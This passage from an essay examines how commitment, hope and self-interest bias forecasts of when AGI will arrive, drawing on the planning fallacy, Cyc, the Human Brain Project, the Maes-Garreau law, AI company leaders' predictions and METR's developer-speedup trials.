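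Simply making a choice can have a similar effect. Knox and Inkster (1968), in *Postdecision Dissonance at Post Time*, asked people at a racetrack to rate their horse's chances on a seven-point scale. Those about to place a $2 bet gave an average of 3.48, while those who had just placed one gave 4.81. Placing the bet had taught them nothing new about the horses. The usual explanation is that people find it uncomfortable to doubt a choice they can no longer undo. A researcher who has spent 20 years on one design has much more reason to feel that discomfort than someone who has bet $2.

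Persistence alone does not show that a builder thinks a design is likely to work. Suppose a design costs $100 million to develop and would be worth $200 million if it worked. At the start, the project is worthwhile on average only if its chance of success is above 50%. Once the laboratory has spent $90 million, it needs to spend only $10 million more, so a chance above 5% is enough. A laboratory that continues at that point may be acting rationally even if it expects to fail.

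### Planning from the inside

Builders also underestimate how long their work will take. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, studied this with 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their final-year theses. An interviewer asked each student for their best prediction of when they would hand in the thesis, and for the dates they would expect if everything went as well or as badly as possible.

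| Prediction | Average days predicted | Students who finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, about 1.6 times their best estimate. This average is too low because it leaves out four students who had still not finished two semesters later. More than half the students missed the date they had given for the worst case.

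The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go to plan, even when one knows that most similar projects have run late. Buehler and colleagues argue that it comes from taking an internal perspective. People imagine the steps to finishing a thesis, for example, but seldom include a broken computer or a bout of flu. When students estimated when they would finish their theses, their best estimates were much closer to their best case than to their worst. Taking an external perspective would mean starting from how long similar work took before. People often neglect that record, or blame past delays on causes that seem unlikely to recur, such as a visit from the in-laws.

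None of this requires a strong wish to finish early, although Buehler and colleagues suspect that people are quickest to dismiss their own record when they dislike what it implies. Some optimism may also be meant to impress others. *Planning Fallacy*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, quotes Wikipedia's account of an experiment in which people who made anonymous predictions showed no optimistic bias, though this is a third-hand report of a single experiment.

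The thesis study also supports the view that builders know things outsiders do not. Students who predicted longer times usually took longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between their best estimates and their actual times, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Their estimates were therefore useful for comparing one thesis with another, although most were too early. Asking for the worst case reduced this bias, but the average error stayed about the same, at 23 days.

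In a later experiment, the bias disappeared when students had to connect their past experience with their prediction. Other people who predicted the students' completion times used past experience more, but overestimated how long the work would take. Outsiders may therefore be right that an AI company's schedule is too short and still predict a date that is too late.

### Founders and inventors

A person starting a business knows much less about the work ahead than a student close to finishing a thesis. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 new business owners. Of these, 81% gave their business at least a 7 in 10 chance of success, and 33% gave it a 10 in 10 chance. The owners gave other businesses like their own a noticeably lower chance, about 6 in 10 on average.

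Of the owners, 33% rated their success as certain and another 48% put their chances at seven in ten or better, so at least two thirds of the businesses would have to succeed for the answers to be well calibrated. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Daniel Kahneman puts the chance that a small American business survives five years at about 35%. Survival and success differ, since some owners close a healthy business to retire, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

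Poorly prepared owners were about as optimistic as well-prepared ones. This makes a founder's confidence a doubtful sign of private knowledge, since the better prepared should have known that their chances were better. Cooper and colleagues suspected that the owners had talked up their choice to themselves after making it, as the racetrack bettors seem to have done.

Thomas Åstebro studied inventors who had paid a Canadian programme to assess their inventions. The inventions entered his sample before anyone knew how they would turn out, which is an advantage over most stories about stubborn inventors. Of the 1,091 inventions in *The Return to Independent Invention* (2003), only 75 reached the market. Of those, 60% lost money, while six earned returns above 1,400%. Money spread across all the inventions would have earned about 11% a year, almost entirely because of a few big successes.

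The programme advised many of the inventors to stop. *Inventor Perseverance After Being Told to Quit* (Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza, 2007) found that about half of these inventors kept spending time on their inventions and about a third kept spending money. Those who were more optimistic, or had already spent more, put in more after the advice. The advice was good, since Kahneman reports that only five of the 411 inventions with the lowest grade reached the market and none succeeded. Some of the others may have failed only because their inventors gave up, but too many inventors persisted despite the advice for this to be the whole explanation.

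The inventors who persisted ignored a skilled outsider's opinion at their own expense. But assessors can grade a new kind of tap or toy by comparing it with thousands of earlier products. An outsider judging a design for AGI has no such products to compare it with, so a builder who rejects that outsider's advice is rejecting much weaker evidence.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium set up by American technology companies. He thought that computers learned slowly because they started with so little knowledge. His staff would therefore write down, in a logical language, the facts that everybody takes for granted, such as that people are smaller than houses and live in them. He expected that once Cyc had enough of these facts, it could learn the rest by reading.

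When Lenat (1989) wrote *When Will Machines Learn?*, Cyc had about half a million entries. He expected it to have about 5 million by mid-1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994. At roughly that point, he expected it to become more efficient to let Cyc learn mostly on its own. He jokingly answered his title with "September 1, 1994", and expected colleagues to count him as a learning researcher again in the late 1990s. His standing in the field and ten years of his work depended on the result.

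In 1994 the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt questioned Cyc in a short session and found that its knowledge and reasoning fell short of the claims made for it, according to Stanford Magazine. In MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005), Lenat still hoped that Cyc would one day read unassisted, but he thought it could easily take another two decades before a greatly expanded Cyc underlay countless other programs. In 1989 the turning point had been expected in about five years. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) announced that Cyc was ready. But Liu, in *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, finds no evidence of general intelligence after 40 years and 30 million rules, and adds that the company's secrecy made it harder to judge.

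Lenat told the 2005 reporter that perhaps half of his company's funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go. People often blame missed deadlines on outside causes like this, and the explanation may well be true of the later years. It cannot explain the missed date of 1994, because for the previous decade the project had steady support from MCC and few obligations beyond reporting its progress once or twice a year.

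Lenat's estimate of the labour was about right, but he was wrong about what it would achieve. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* reports his estimate that encoding an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years, and Liu puts the actual total at 2,000.

Lenat did not always sound certain. He wrote that he and his colleague Mary Shepherd had begun "knowing we had little chance of success" (Lenat, 1995). Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable* quotes a profile that puts his starting estimate at 10 to 20%. If he held that view in 1984, he was a committed builder with a modest estimate, and the failure of Cyc does not count against that estimate. But both accounts date from around or after the 1994 deadline, and he may have remembered his early doubts as larger than they were. The 1989 article gives a schedule but does not estimate the chance of success.

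By 1989 Lenat had some private evidence from his team, which was finding that each new fact took less work to enter than the last. This was encouraging for data entry, but it was little evidence that Cyc would be able to learn by itself, which was the part of the plan most in doubt.

Not everyone regards the idea as refuted. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus argues that getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done", even if nobody will replace a language model with Cyc itself. Lenat's dates could be badly wrong even if Marcus is right.

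### What Cyc cost

Sarma and colleagues took their $500 million figure for Cyc from the article in Communications of the ACM, which says that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC, starting in 1983. Other figures are much lower.

| Source | Cost | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Sarma and colleagues | $500 million | One decade |
| Cycorp, Lenat's company | $100 million | First decade |
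| Liu | $200 million | 40 years |

A 2001 estimate was lower still, at about $50 million and 500 person-years by then. Cycorp also claims "hundreds of millions" in research and development over more than three decades, which is consistent with Liu's total.

The larger figure, $500 million, does not fit the size of the team. MCC employed about 400 people, several dozen of whom worked for Lenat. If 40 people worked for ten years, $500 million would come to $1.25 million per person per year, compared with $100,000 from Liu's figures. If 400 researchers had worked for ten years, they would have put in 4,000 person-years, twice what Liu counts for the whole project. The most likely explanation is that the article gave the consortium's staff and budget as Cyc's. It also dates the funding from a year before Cyc began.

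Cyc's first decade therefore probably cost $100 million or less, which would make the RAND figure at least five times too high. The correction strengthens RAND's point that AI spending is far larger now than in earlier booms. It also makes Cyc a weaker test of symbolic AI, since nobody has spent anything like a modern AI budget on that path.

### The Human Brain Project

In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED conference in Oxford that it would be possible to build a human brain within ten years. He said that if he succeeded, a hologram would give a talk. Markram already led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which was building a detailed computer model of a small piece of rat brain. In 2013 the European Union began funding the larger Human Brain Project, which he had proposed.

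Blue Brain's model, published in 2015, contained about 31,000 neurons from the rat's cortex, and a human brain has nearly three million times as many. By then hundreds of neuroscientists had signed an open letter criticising the Human Brain Project's aims and management, and the project had replaced the small executive committee through which Markram had helped run it. The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced detailed digital brain atlases, a shared computing platform called EBRAINS and personalised models for planning epilepsy surgery, but it did not produce a working copy of a human brain.

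Markram's ten years ended without an emulation, even if they are counted from 2013, when the European money arrived. Why he got the date wrong is less clear. He may have reasoned only from his own project, extrapolating from a small model to a whole brain. He may also have known that the date was ambitious and hoped that it would attract support. Buehler and colleagues note that people who propose large public projects sometimes give deliberately optimistic estimates to win approval. Because the project changed leadership, nobody carried out Markram's original plan in full, but that does little to excuse the forecast, which should have allowed for such trouble.

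### The neural-network researchers

Anyone who treated devotion to a design as a warning sign, as the cases of Lenat and Markram might suggest, would have counted it against neural networks in 1983. Elaine Rich's AI textbook of that year gave them two sentences, saying that attempts to build learning programs from random networks had not succeeded and that the book would not discuss them further. Patrick Winston's textbook, the most widely used of its time, omitted them, although he specialised in learning and computer vision, the fields that neural networks now dominate.

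A small group continued anyway, often under other names such as "pattern recognition". Geoffrey Hinton began working on neural networks in the 1970s, and LeCun and Yoshua Bengio in the 1980s. In 2012 AlexNet, built by Hinton and two of his students, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award. An outsider who had discounted their estimates because they had spent their careers on one idea would have made a serious mistake.

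The skeptics had commitments of their own, since the field's seemingly neutral verdict came largely from people trained in a rival approach. Communications of the ACM identifies seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. The eight people who wrote them all had degrees from MIT or Stanford, the centres of symbolic AI, and three had written their doctoral theses under Marvin Minsky, who had co-written a well-known critique of early neural networks.

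People who favoured the right design could still be wrong about when it would succeed. In 1958 the US Navy presented the perceptron, an early neural network designed by Frank Rosenblatt. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected such a machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The Navy hoped to finish the first one that could read and write in about a year, for $100,000. Neural networks are now the leading approach to AI, but the one-year forecast was wrong by more than half a century.

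The success of neural networks does not show that their supporters estimated the odds correctly, because a single outcome cannot show that a probability was right. Much of what made networks succeed came from outside the field, including fast graphics chips built for video games and millions of labelled pictures from the internet, so in 1985, 20% might have been a better estimate of their chances than 90%.

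### Why famous cases cannot settle the question

Commitment is a useful warning sign only if it is more common among builders whose designs fail. Almost any design that gets far enough to be tested has somebody devoted to it. Suppose that 90% of successful designs have devoted builders, and so do 80% of unsuccessful ones. Learning that the builders are devoted would multiply the odds of success by 0.9/0.8, raising a 10% chance to 11%. If the percentages were the other way round, the chance would fall to 9%. Nobody knows the real percentages, but unless they differ a great deal, an outsider can learn very little about a design's chances from its builders' commitment.

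Famous examples cannot supply these percentages, because people remember projects for how they ended. Suppose 100 designs each have a devoted team. Five succeed, ten fail so expensively that people still talk about them, and the other 85 fail and are forgotten. Anyone who counts only the remembered cases will find a success rate of 33%, when the true rate is 5%. A writer who collects only cautionary tales will instead underestimate the rate. Psychology papers rarely mention halls that opened on time, but the Sydney Opera House appears in many accounts of bad planning, including that of Buehler and colleagues, because it opened ten years late and cost $102 million instead of $7 million.

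Åstebro's sample avoids this problem, but there is nothing like it for AI. A comparable sample would include every AI research programme funded in, say, 1985, with its builders' stated odds, how committed they were, and how the programme turned out. Committed builders can be badly wrong, as with Cyc and the Human Brain Project, or right when most of their colleagues are wrong, as with neural networks. Without such a sample, a forecaster can't tell from these cases how much to subtract from the estimate of someone who is building a system today.

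### The builder's defence

A builder accused of overconfidence might reply with the following argument.

1. Builders have evidence that outsiders do not, such as unpublished results and knowledge of which problems are nearly solved.
2. Confidence makes builders work harder and helps them attract colleagues and money.
3. More effort makes the design more likely to succeed.
4. So a builder's estimate should be higher than an outsider's, and outsiders should not treat the difference as bias.

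The premise about private evidence has reasonable support, since the students' predictions contained real information about their theses. But private evidence can be unfavorable, so having more of it does not always justify a higher estimate. To justify one, the evidence must also be relevant to the part of the design that is in doubt, and the builder must use it in the estimate. Lenat's data-entry results were not relevant enough to the part in doubt. Well-prepared and poorly prepared founders were equally optimistic, which suggests that many of them had not used what they knew.

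Confidence probably increases effort in many cases, since few people work weekends on a project they expect to fail. But it can also reduce effort, because a student who is sure of finishing early may put off starting.

The weakest premise is that effort makes success more likely, at least by as much as the argument needs. Effort helps only if the design can work at all. An estimate of a design's chances can be split into two parts:

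P(success) = P(the design can work) × P(success given that it can work).

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a design can reach AGI. If it can, a team working normally has a 40% chance of getting there, and an exceptionally determined team has an 80% chance. Determination then doubles the overall probability from 12% to 24%. But no amount of work can raise it above 30%, because work cannot change whether the design is capable of AGI. A builder who announces an 80% chance has ignored the possibility that the design cannot work. Lenat may have made this mistake with Cyc. His team put in the labour he had estimated, but the expected ability did not appear.

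The premise is even weaker when the question is which path will reach advanced AI first. Rival teams are confident too, and extra effort that speeds up every path equally does not change any path's chance of coming first. A builder's effort raises that chance only if it exceeds the effort of rivals, and builders absorbed in their own plans may not know how hard their rivals are working.

Even if all the premises are true, they justify only some increase over an outsider's estimate. A builder who wants others to accept a particular figure has to say what the private evidence is about and how much difference the extra effort makes. Companies often have good commercial reasons to keep such evidence secret, but outsiders cannot give full weight to results they have not seen.

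### Preferring a path because it seems safer

People can become attached to a path without building it or owning shares in it. For example, some argue that the world would be safer if brain emulation arrived before other kinds of advanced AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his discussion of the arguments.

| Reason to prefer emulation first | Objection |
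|---|---|
| People understand how human minds behave | They know less about how modified emulations would behave, and engineers could design other AI to be understandable |
| Emulations would inherit human values | This may need a more exact copy than useful work does, and human values are often not very good |
| The change to a world with advanced AI might be slower and easier to control | It is unclear why it would be slower, and a slow change makes it likelier that several powers compete |

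Even if emulations came first, somebody might later build another kind of AI, and the world would have to survive a second transition. Fast, capable emulations might help to manage it. Research meant for emulation could also instead produce AI that borrows from the brain without copying it, which Bostrom considers probably worse. He concludes that emulation would probably reduce the danger of the first transition, but that its effect on the total danger is unclear.

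These arguments all concern what would happen if emulation came first, not how fast microscopes are improving or whether anyone can record from a whole living brain. Yet people can easily slide from thinking a path would be better to thinking it is likelier. Suppose someone decides that emulation would be safer, which is a good reason to support it. They read about scanning methods, attend meetings with people who work on them and think through in detail how the remaining problems might be solved. When they answer a survey about which path will come first, emulation is the one they can picture best, so their estimate rises from 5% to 15%, even though no step along the way felt like wishful thinking.

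The case for promoting emulation adds to the temptation because, according to the guide, it is stronger for someone who expects emulation and other AI to arrive at around the same time. An advocate who concedes that emulation is decades behind therefore weakens their own proposal, even though they concede nothing about safety. They could avoid this pressure by remembering that a project with a small chance of success may still be worth funding if the benefit is large enough.

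An advocate of brain emulation can check whether preference has raised their estimate of its chances by imagining that the safety arguments showed emulation to be the most dangerous path. The cost of mapping a mouse brain and the number of neurons that researchers can record at once would not change. If the advocate's estimate would fall anyway, part of it came from the preference.

A moral argument can legitimately change the probability only by changing what people do. In the earlier race example, emulation supplied 0.5 points of a total yearly rate of 8.5%, which gave it a 6% chance of coming first. If the safety argument persuaded funders to spend enough to double emulation's rate, that chance would rise to 1/9, or 11%. An advocate can't justify an estimate of 30% by arguing that the world would be better off if emulation came first, but can justify 11% by showing that the funders are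 likely to be persuaded and that their money would double the rate.

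## Preferred timelines in forecasts of AI

Builders can justify some of their optimism by the work they will do, but most people who publish a date for AGI have little power to bring it forward. If these forecasters' hopes affect their dates, their forecasts get worse. Researchers have looked for signs of this in forecasters' ages and professions, and one well-known forecaster has described how his own hopes affected his judgement.

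### Dates just before death

In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kelly (2007) reported that some colleagues of Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. They expected this to become possible soon after the Singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and the future becomes impossible to predict. Maes noticed that they tended to predict the Singularity would come shortly before they could expect to die.

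Maes presented her evidence in a 1993 talk. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Kelly quotes, she gathered all the public predictions of mind copying she could find, compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn 70, and found that the two matched in every case. But Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check how close the matches were or whom she left out.

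Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, then made his own list of Singularity predictions. About half fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming each forecaster lives to 100. The journalist Joel Garreau had noticed similar hopes about other technologies, so Kelly proposed a "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person making them.

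Kelly's list supports a much weaker claim than Maes's. For a 40-year-old who will live to 100, any date in the next 60 years counts as within their lifetime, even one 50 years before their death. Also, only half of the cases fit, not "most" of them.

Some of the dates on the list are misleading too. Kelly gave 2004 for the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had spread his probability over the whole 21st century and beyond. He gave 2070 for Marvin Minsky, who had also said "5 to 500 years". He gave 2005 for Eliezer Yudkowsky, but in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) had proposed a target of 2010, preferably 2005, and warned that this was "not the most likely date". Yudkowsky wanted AI early because he feared that nanotechnology, engineering on the scale of molecules, might destroy humanity first.

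In the mailing-list post *Re: Singularity?*, Yudkowsky estimated 2020 for AI researchers working without him in charge, and said he would like to have it done by 2005. His 1999 post *>H: The next 100 months* contains a "hoped-for timeline" in which his institute announces that it is testing an AI in July 2007. He also once gave a range of 2005 to 2020, so Kelly's date of 2005 was either a wish or the earliest end of a forecast. Yudkowsky was in his mid-twenties in 2005, so either way it is not an example of a predicted date just before the predictor's death.

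The inventor Ray Kurzweil fits the pattern better. In 2024, at 76, he told an audience that by 2029 a diligent person would gain a year of life expectancy for every year that passed, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). He admitted that dying before then "would be a setback". But he was much younger when he first predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by the same year, and a single case is poor evidence for a law.

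Kelly himself suggested another explanation, that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death, so the futures they can picture fall within their lifetimes. If so, people with no wish to live forever would predict the same dates.

### Armstrong and Sotala's test

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the claim on a larger collection of predictions. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped to found, had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, such as the middle of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. He and Sotala counted 62 as expert and 33 as non-expert.

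Of the 55 predictions for which the forecaster's date of death could be estimated, only 12 (22%) fell within five years before or after the expected death. That is close to chance. If the predicted dates had been spread evenly over the 60 years around each forecaster's expected death, about nine would have fallen in that ten-year band.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes another test on a later version of the data. If everyone expected AI to arrive just before their own death, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of about 50 years and a 60-year-old a wait of about 20, so the correlation between age and predicted wait would be close to −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, or almost none. Kelly's weaker version also has little support. Among 46 people's earliest predictions, 19 put AI before the person's expected death at 80, and 27 put it later.

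AI Impacts takes this as evidence that wishful thinking doesn't strongly influence predicted dates for AI. It also notes that the law might still hold for mind copying, which could save a person's life more directly than human-level AI. The tests are good evidence against one wish, but they can't rule out a wish for funding, for fame or for a favourite theory to succeed, because those wishes need not depend on age in the same way.

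Armstrong and Sotala found that 34% of expert predictions and 39% of non-expert ones put AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. One popular explanation is that researchers who predict AI in about 20 years make their work seem important without risking embarrassment before they retire.

The idea that researchers choose dates beyond the end of their careers fits a 55-year-old better than a 30-year-old, who will still be working when the predicted date arrives. If researchers did choose dates this way, younger ones would predict longer waits, so the near-zero correlation between age and predicted wait is also evidence against the idea.

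A forecaster can keep predicting that AGI is 20 years away without being irrational. A radioactive atom that has not decayed after a century has the same expected wait as it did at the start. Similarly, if AGI had a constant hazard rate of 3.5% a year, the median wait would be about 20 years (0.69/0.035) in both 1960 and 2010. A constant rate is hard to defend for a field that has changed so much, but a forecaster could reach this answer without preferring any particular timeline.

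Armstrong and Sotala call the cluster weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. They found stronger evidence that experts disagreed widely, often by 50 years, and gave much the same spread of dates as non-experts. Many of the experts may have been guessing, and a round figure like 20 years is a natural guess.

### Which predictions reach the public

Even if every forecaster were unbiased, a collection of published predictions could lean towards early dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. People who expect AI in ten years have more incentive to write about it than people who expect it in a hundred, and publishers have more incentive to print the earlier predictions.

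The way a collector records predictions can add to this distortion. Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Singularity Institute's database originally included Kurzweil's prediction but not Kapor's, because "not by 2029" does not give a date for AI.

AI Impacts imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of the 21st century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the other five have no reason to. The median of the predictions in these books is therefore in the 2020s, about 25 years before the median of all ten beliefs, which is around 2050, even though none of the ten people made a mistake.

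The effect seems smaller in real data. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys, which people answer whether or not they have something exciting to say. It estimated very roughly that the dates predicted in public statements were less than a decade earlier.

The gap between professions is larger. According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, the median researcher working on AGI expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that field. AI researchers expected it sooner than most other people did. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 13 statements from AGI researchers since 2000 and 16 from other AI researchers. But Müller and Bostrom's survey also found that people who attended AGI conferences predicted earlier dates.

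AGI researchers might give earlier dates because they want AGI, because they know more about it, or because people who already expected it soon were more likely to enter the field. Self-selection alone could produce a large gap between researchers and everyone else. Suppose 1,000 people have studied the same evidence, and half expect AGI in 20 years and half in 60, for an average of 40. Then 100 of them become AGI researchers, 80 from the 20-year half and 20 from the 60-year half. The researchers' average is 28 years, and everyone else's is about 41. A survey of the researchers would give a date 12 years earlier than the whole group's average, even though nobody has changed their mind. Selection shifts the smaller group's average more, and AI Impacts expects the same in the real data.

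To separate the explanations, someone would have to question students before they chose a speciality and again ten years later. If self-selection were responsible, the gap would exist from the start. If the gap opened later and the AGI researchers also became better at predicting the next few years of progress, expertise would be the likely cause. If it opened later without that improvement, that would suggest wishful thinking or loyalty to the field. AI Impacts had only statements that people made after choosing their professions, so it could not distinguish between these explanations.

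AI Impacts also proposes checking whether people who think AI will be good for society expect it sooner. A correlation would suggest that preferences affect forecasts, but a person who thinks engineers solve most problems quickly might expect AI to be both early and safe, whatever they prefer.

### Yudkowsky on his younger self

In the late 1990s, Yudkowsky wanted the Singularity to come as fast as possible, and he later wrote about how this had affected his thinking. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* reconstructs an argument he believed in 1997. He reasoned that people did not know whether life had a meaning, and that a superintelligence could find out. If life had no meaning, people would lose nothing by building a superintelligence. He concluded that building one was the right thing to do.

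He writes that he had been good at finding flaws in other people's arguments, and would have found the flaw in this one if he had wanted to. Instead he applied the double standard that Gilovich describes, demanding less proof of ideas he liked. He also felt that he must not slow down, since lives were at stake and nanotechnology might arrive first. So he went ahead with vague ideas of "intelligence" and "meaning" because they were the best he had.

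By 2001 Yudkowsky had accepted that a superintelligence might be dangerous, but he did not stop pursuing one. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he says he may have been reluctant to lose momentum towards the Singularity, but thinks the main reason was that he could not bear to stop saying he was ready to start coding. This was partly because he feared what others would think and partly because he shared their attitude.

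This is a rare first-hand account of motivated reasoning about AI, but it is mostly about whether fast progress would be good, not when it would come. When he wrote about dates in 1999, he said which ones were hopes. His wish for fast progress seems to have distorted his judgement of the danger more than his judgement of the timeline.

The account also has the weaknesses of any memoir. Yudkowsky warns that he doesn't trust his reconstruction of his old ideas. When he wrote the account, he was urging others to take the danger seriously, which gave him a reason to present his earlier enthusiasm as folly. He thinks his love of technology would have done no harm if he had held his own ideas to a higher standard.

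### Company leaders' dates

The heads of AI companies have more at stake in their forecasts than enthusiasts on a mailing list do. Predicting that advanced AI will arrive soon can help them raise money, recruit researchers and persuade customers not to wait. It can also lead to regulation and, if the prediction proves wrong, ridicule.

At the Davos meeting where Amodei predicted Nobel-level models within one to two years, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave AGI about a 50% chance by the end of the decade. Both lead companies that would profit from excitement about AI, so that interest alone does not explain why their forecasts differ. Part of the difference is that they were predicting different things.

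A statement is less informative when the speaker has an interest in making it. In an invented example, a chief executive has a 90% chance of announcing that AGI is near if the company's private evidence supports this, and a 70% chance if it does not. A listener who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the evidence supports it should raise that estimate only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or 56%, after the announcement. If the executive instead says that AGI is far away, the corresponding chances are 10% and 30%, and the listener should lower the estimate to 25%. A statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight, provided the listener has identified the interest correctly.

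Surveys can help check whether working in the AI industry shifts people's forecasts. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported no systematic differences between the forecasts of the computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals on its expert panel. The panel expected slower progress than the heads of leading AI companies did. The similarity between the groups is evidence against a general industry bias, but the executives may still be biased. They may know more than the panel, believe more strongly in their products, or speak with investors in mind, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

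A company's target is different from its forecast. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. When Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced this goal in October 2025, he said the company might "totally fail" to meet it. A target guides staff, and a company may sensibly choose one it thinks it will probably miss. Listing March 2028 as OpenAI's median date in a table of forecasts would repeat Kelly's mistake with Yudkowsky.

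The target is still some evidence about what OpenAI believes, because a company would gain little from a goal its own researchers thought absurd. OpenAI also had a goal of creating an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and announced that month in *Research acceleration* that it had met it. It defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI chose the definition and made the measurements, so this is weaker support for the 2028 date than an outside test would be.

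Forecasters do not always want the early dates they predict. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. If his early dates came only from a wish for AGI to arrive soon, he would have no reason to ask for a slower pace.

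His company may still benefit from the belief that AGI is near, and rules that slow the whole industry could protect whichever companies are ahead. The essay is good evidence against his wanting AGI soon, but not against his having a financial motive to say it is near.

### What developers felt and what METR measured

Many current timelines depend on how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's 2025 trial showed that people who use AI can be unreliable judges of how much it speeds up their own work. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

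The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed the saving was 20%. But the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

Wishful thinking may have caused the developers' error, since it is pleasant to believe that a new tool works. But METR also asked economists and machine-learning experts for predictions, and they expected time savings of 39% and 38%. They were further off than the developers, though they had not spent hours with the tools and had no work of their own to defend. Using AI may also have felt faster because it took less effort, which would be an error of perception rather than wishful thinking.

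The trial is weak evidence of how much AI helps in 2026, because it tested tools from early 2025 on developers who already knew their code thoroughly. In February 2026 METR published newer results, in which developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates included a small slowdown. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some developers would not take part if they had to work without AI, and others held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for.

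A forecaster who still relies on the 2025 result to argue that AI cannot speed up research is using old evidence, perhaps because it suits them. But engineers' impressions of a speed-up differed from the measured effect, which is still a reason to distrust any timeline based on such impressions.

### Fear, urgency and a sceptic's reputation

People who dread AGI may also misjudge its date. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, an essay posted in mid-2025, suggests that some warnings about AI come from personal distress that has little to do with AI. People who feel this way meet others who do too, and by confirming one another's alarm they make the danger seem steadily closer. The essay proposes that they reconsider if the world in 2028 feels much as it did in 2025 and AGI still seems imminent.

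The essay concedes that the danger may be real and that its psychological explanation would be hard to disprove. A reply points out that 2028 is a poor test, because most people with short timelines expect nothing terrible by then and consider 2032 to 2037 the most likely period. If a forecast is distorted in this way, its predicted date should keep moving later as earlier dates pass, but some recent forecasts have not followed this pattern. In 2026, for example, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder to an earlier date, after a year in which he had found progress slower than he had predicted. That is one forecaster over a short period, and the experiments on fear don't reliably show which direction the bias would take.

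Urgency can affect a forecaster's date even when the forecaster isn't distressed. Someone who believes that preparations will take ten years has a reason to talk about the chance that AGI arrives in five. A 10% chance of an early arrival may well justify starting now, but it is a mistake to raise the estimate to 50% because action is needed. Yudkowsky's 2010 target came from this kind of reasoning, since he called it a probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies.

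Sceptical scientists known for saying that AGI is far away would also lose standing if it came soon, and they can delay that loss by raising the standard for what counts as AGI. After the funding collapse of the 1980s, some AI researchers became unwilling to give dates in public because they feared raising expectations again. The panels that underestimated recent progress on some measures may have included people with these habits, though no one has shown that this caused their errors.

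Brooks puts his reputation at risk by publishing dated predictions in *predictions scorecard* and colouring each one to show whether he was right, too pessimistic or too optimistic. In an early update, he noted that none had yet been wrong and that his record could only get worse.

In many of his predictions, Brooks gives a year before which something will not happen. A sceptic can make such predictions safer by choosing earlier years, since they fail only if the event happens before the stated year. Brooks allowed for this by planning a separate colour for predictions that came true but whose event had still not happened years later, which a sceptic who wanted only to look right would have no reason to do.

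### A motive does not refute a belief

An ingenious critic can find a motive for any forecast of when AGI will arrive. The critic can say that someone who expects it in 2028 wants funding, attention or eternal life, and that someone who expects it in 2070 wants to defend an old opinion or avoid worrying. A motive alone does not refute a forecast, because the same argument would rule out every date.

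Suppose a critic proves that Kurzweil predicts AGI by 2029 because he wants to live, and would have predicted it whatever the evidence was. His prediction is then no evidence about when AGI will arrive. A listener who gave AGI by 2029 a 30% probability before hearing him should return to 30%. Lowering it to 10% would treat his hope as evidence that AGI will come later, but his hope has no effect on how fast computing grows.

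How much a motive matters also depends on whether others can check the forecast. If an executive gives only a date, listeners have to rely on the executive's judgement, so anything that might distort it is relevant. Others can check measurements and a calculation, if the executive provides them, regardless of motive. Crox found the error in Cotra's model by comparing her figure for algorithmic progress with later data, without needing to know which date she had hoped for.

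## Methods for keeping preference out of the estimate

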